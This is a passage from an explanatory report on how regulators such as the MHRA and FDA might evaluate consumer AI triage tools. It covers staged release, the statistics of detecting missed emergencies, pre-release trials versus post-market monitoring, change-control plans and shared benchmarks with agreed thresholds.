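The NHS App's expansion to 200,000 patients in London could serve as such a learner stage. If each patient made one contact and 1% of contacts were emergencies, there would be 2,000 emergencies. Researchers who identified them all could estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 1.3 percentage points. If 5% of the emergencies were sepsis, they could estimate sensitivity for sepsis only to within about 6 points. A learner stage can therefore support a decision about the tool as a whole sooner than a decision about each dangerous illness. Both decisions require someone to follow up the people whom the tool reassured.

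One risk of staged authorisation is that refusing the next stage becomes difficult once thousands of staff and patients depend on a tool, particularly if the government has announced a date for the national launch. The MHRA would therefore need to publish each stage's pass mark before that stage began.

### How much proof before release

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do, and should at least show outside researchers that it handles emergencies safely. The British public appears to agree. In a Health Foundation survey of 8,000 people, 72% preferred strong evidence requirements for AI even if they slowed its introduction, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI*. But the question described the trade-off in general terms, and someone who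 can't get an appointment might answer differently.

Business groups emphasise the risks of delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment, and names underserved communities among those who could benefit. The Chamber's members include companies that would have to pay for the tests, but that doesn't determine whether the argument is sound. Even a mediocre app could save lives where the alternative is a two-day walk to a clinic.

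A hypothetical example illustrates the disagreement over whether to study a tool before releasing it. A region with few doctors has 100,000 contacts a month, 1% of them emergencies, and gets 70% of those emergencies to care in time. A new tool might raise that share to 85% or lower it to 60%, and a six-month study would show which. Over those six months, waiting for the study would mean 900 more people miss timely care if the tool is good, while releasing it at once would mean 600 more do if it is bad.

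If the region would notice a bad tool after six months of use and withdraw it, immediate release does more good than harm on average when the tool has at least a 40% chance of being good. If nobody would notice for five years, a bad tool would deprive 6,000 people of timely care, and the chance would have to be at least 87%. The case for early release therefore depends heavily on whether the region can detect failure, and places with few doctors often also have poor records, which make failure harder to detect. Releasing the tool to a random half of clinics would halve the early benefit or harm and provide a comparison group.

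In its discussion paper, the FDA similarly asks whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for better monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this exchange, arguing that a study before release tests one version of a model on one population and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Lenz, who advises device companies, says the FDA has offered similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

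A regulator that makes this exchange must be able to enforce the second half of it. When the FDA asked earlier how to monitor AI devices in use, patients called for stronger reporting, while device companies opposed new requirements, MedTech Dive reports. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers held responsible for safety and performance because the groups consider them best equipped to evaluate their products. Developers know their models best, but only the health service can find out which patients were later hospitalised. If the law makes developers responsible without giving them or an independent evaluator access to hospital records, missed emergencies will go undetected.

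Rapid model changes make long trials difficult, as the Swedish mammography trial showed, but they are less of an obstacle to shorter tests. A supplier can run a new version through thousands of written cases in a day, and a large service can compare it with the old version on real users within weeks. American law also allows a predetermined change control plan, in which the supplier agrees in advance with the FDA which changes it may make and how it will test each one. Such a plan could let a supplier correct the wording of its questions after a short test but require a new accuracy study if it replaced the underlying model. Changes by the model's developer are harder to control because the supplier may not know about them, so the FDA is asking how contracts and technical controls could alert suppliers.

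### Shared tests and agreed thresholds

The FDA is considering shared benchmarks for generative AI, which would make products easier to compare. Two precedents are FIND's private collection of X-rays and the brain samples that the European Commission supplied to makers of BSE tests. A public body could hold a secret set of triage cases, run each product on them and publish the results.

The public body would also have to limit repeated attempts. If the pass mark is 93% on 300 emergencies, a tool with a true sensitivity of 90% has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If its maker submits 20 equally good versions, each tested on a fresh set of the same size, the chance that at least one passes is roughly 60%. Publishing every attempt, including the failures, would let buyers see how many came before a pass.

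Even a well-kept test set would still measure performance on written cases, with the limits described earlier. It could keep bad tools off the market more reliably than it could show that a tool was safe for the public.

Someone also has to decide what score is good enough. PRIMARY-AI, a proposed framework for evaluating AI in primary care, is meant to help experts agree on how much evidence each use of AI should require. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports that the framework's developers found substantial gaps in evidence about fairness, accessibility and people's needs, and no agreed evidence thresholds for patient triage. The review also proposes a grid that shows whether a study measured safety separately by age, ethnicity, language and other characteristics.

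If experts agreed on thresholds, regulators would have a firmer standard than each company's own pass mark. But choosing a threshold is partly a moral decision, and patients have as much right as doctors to take part in it.
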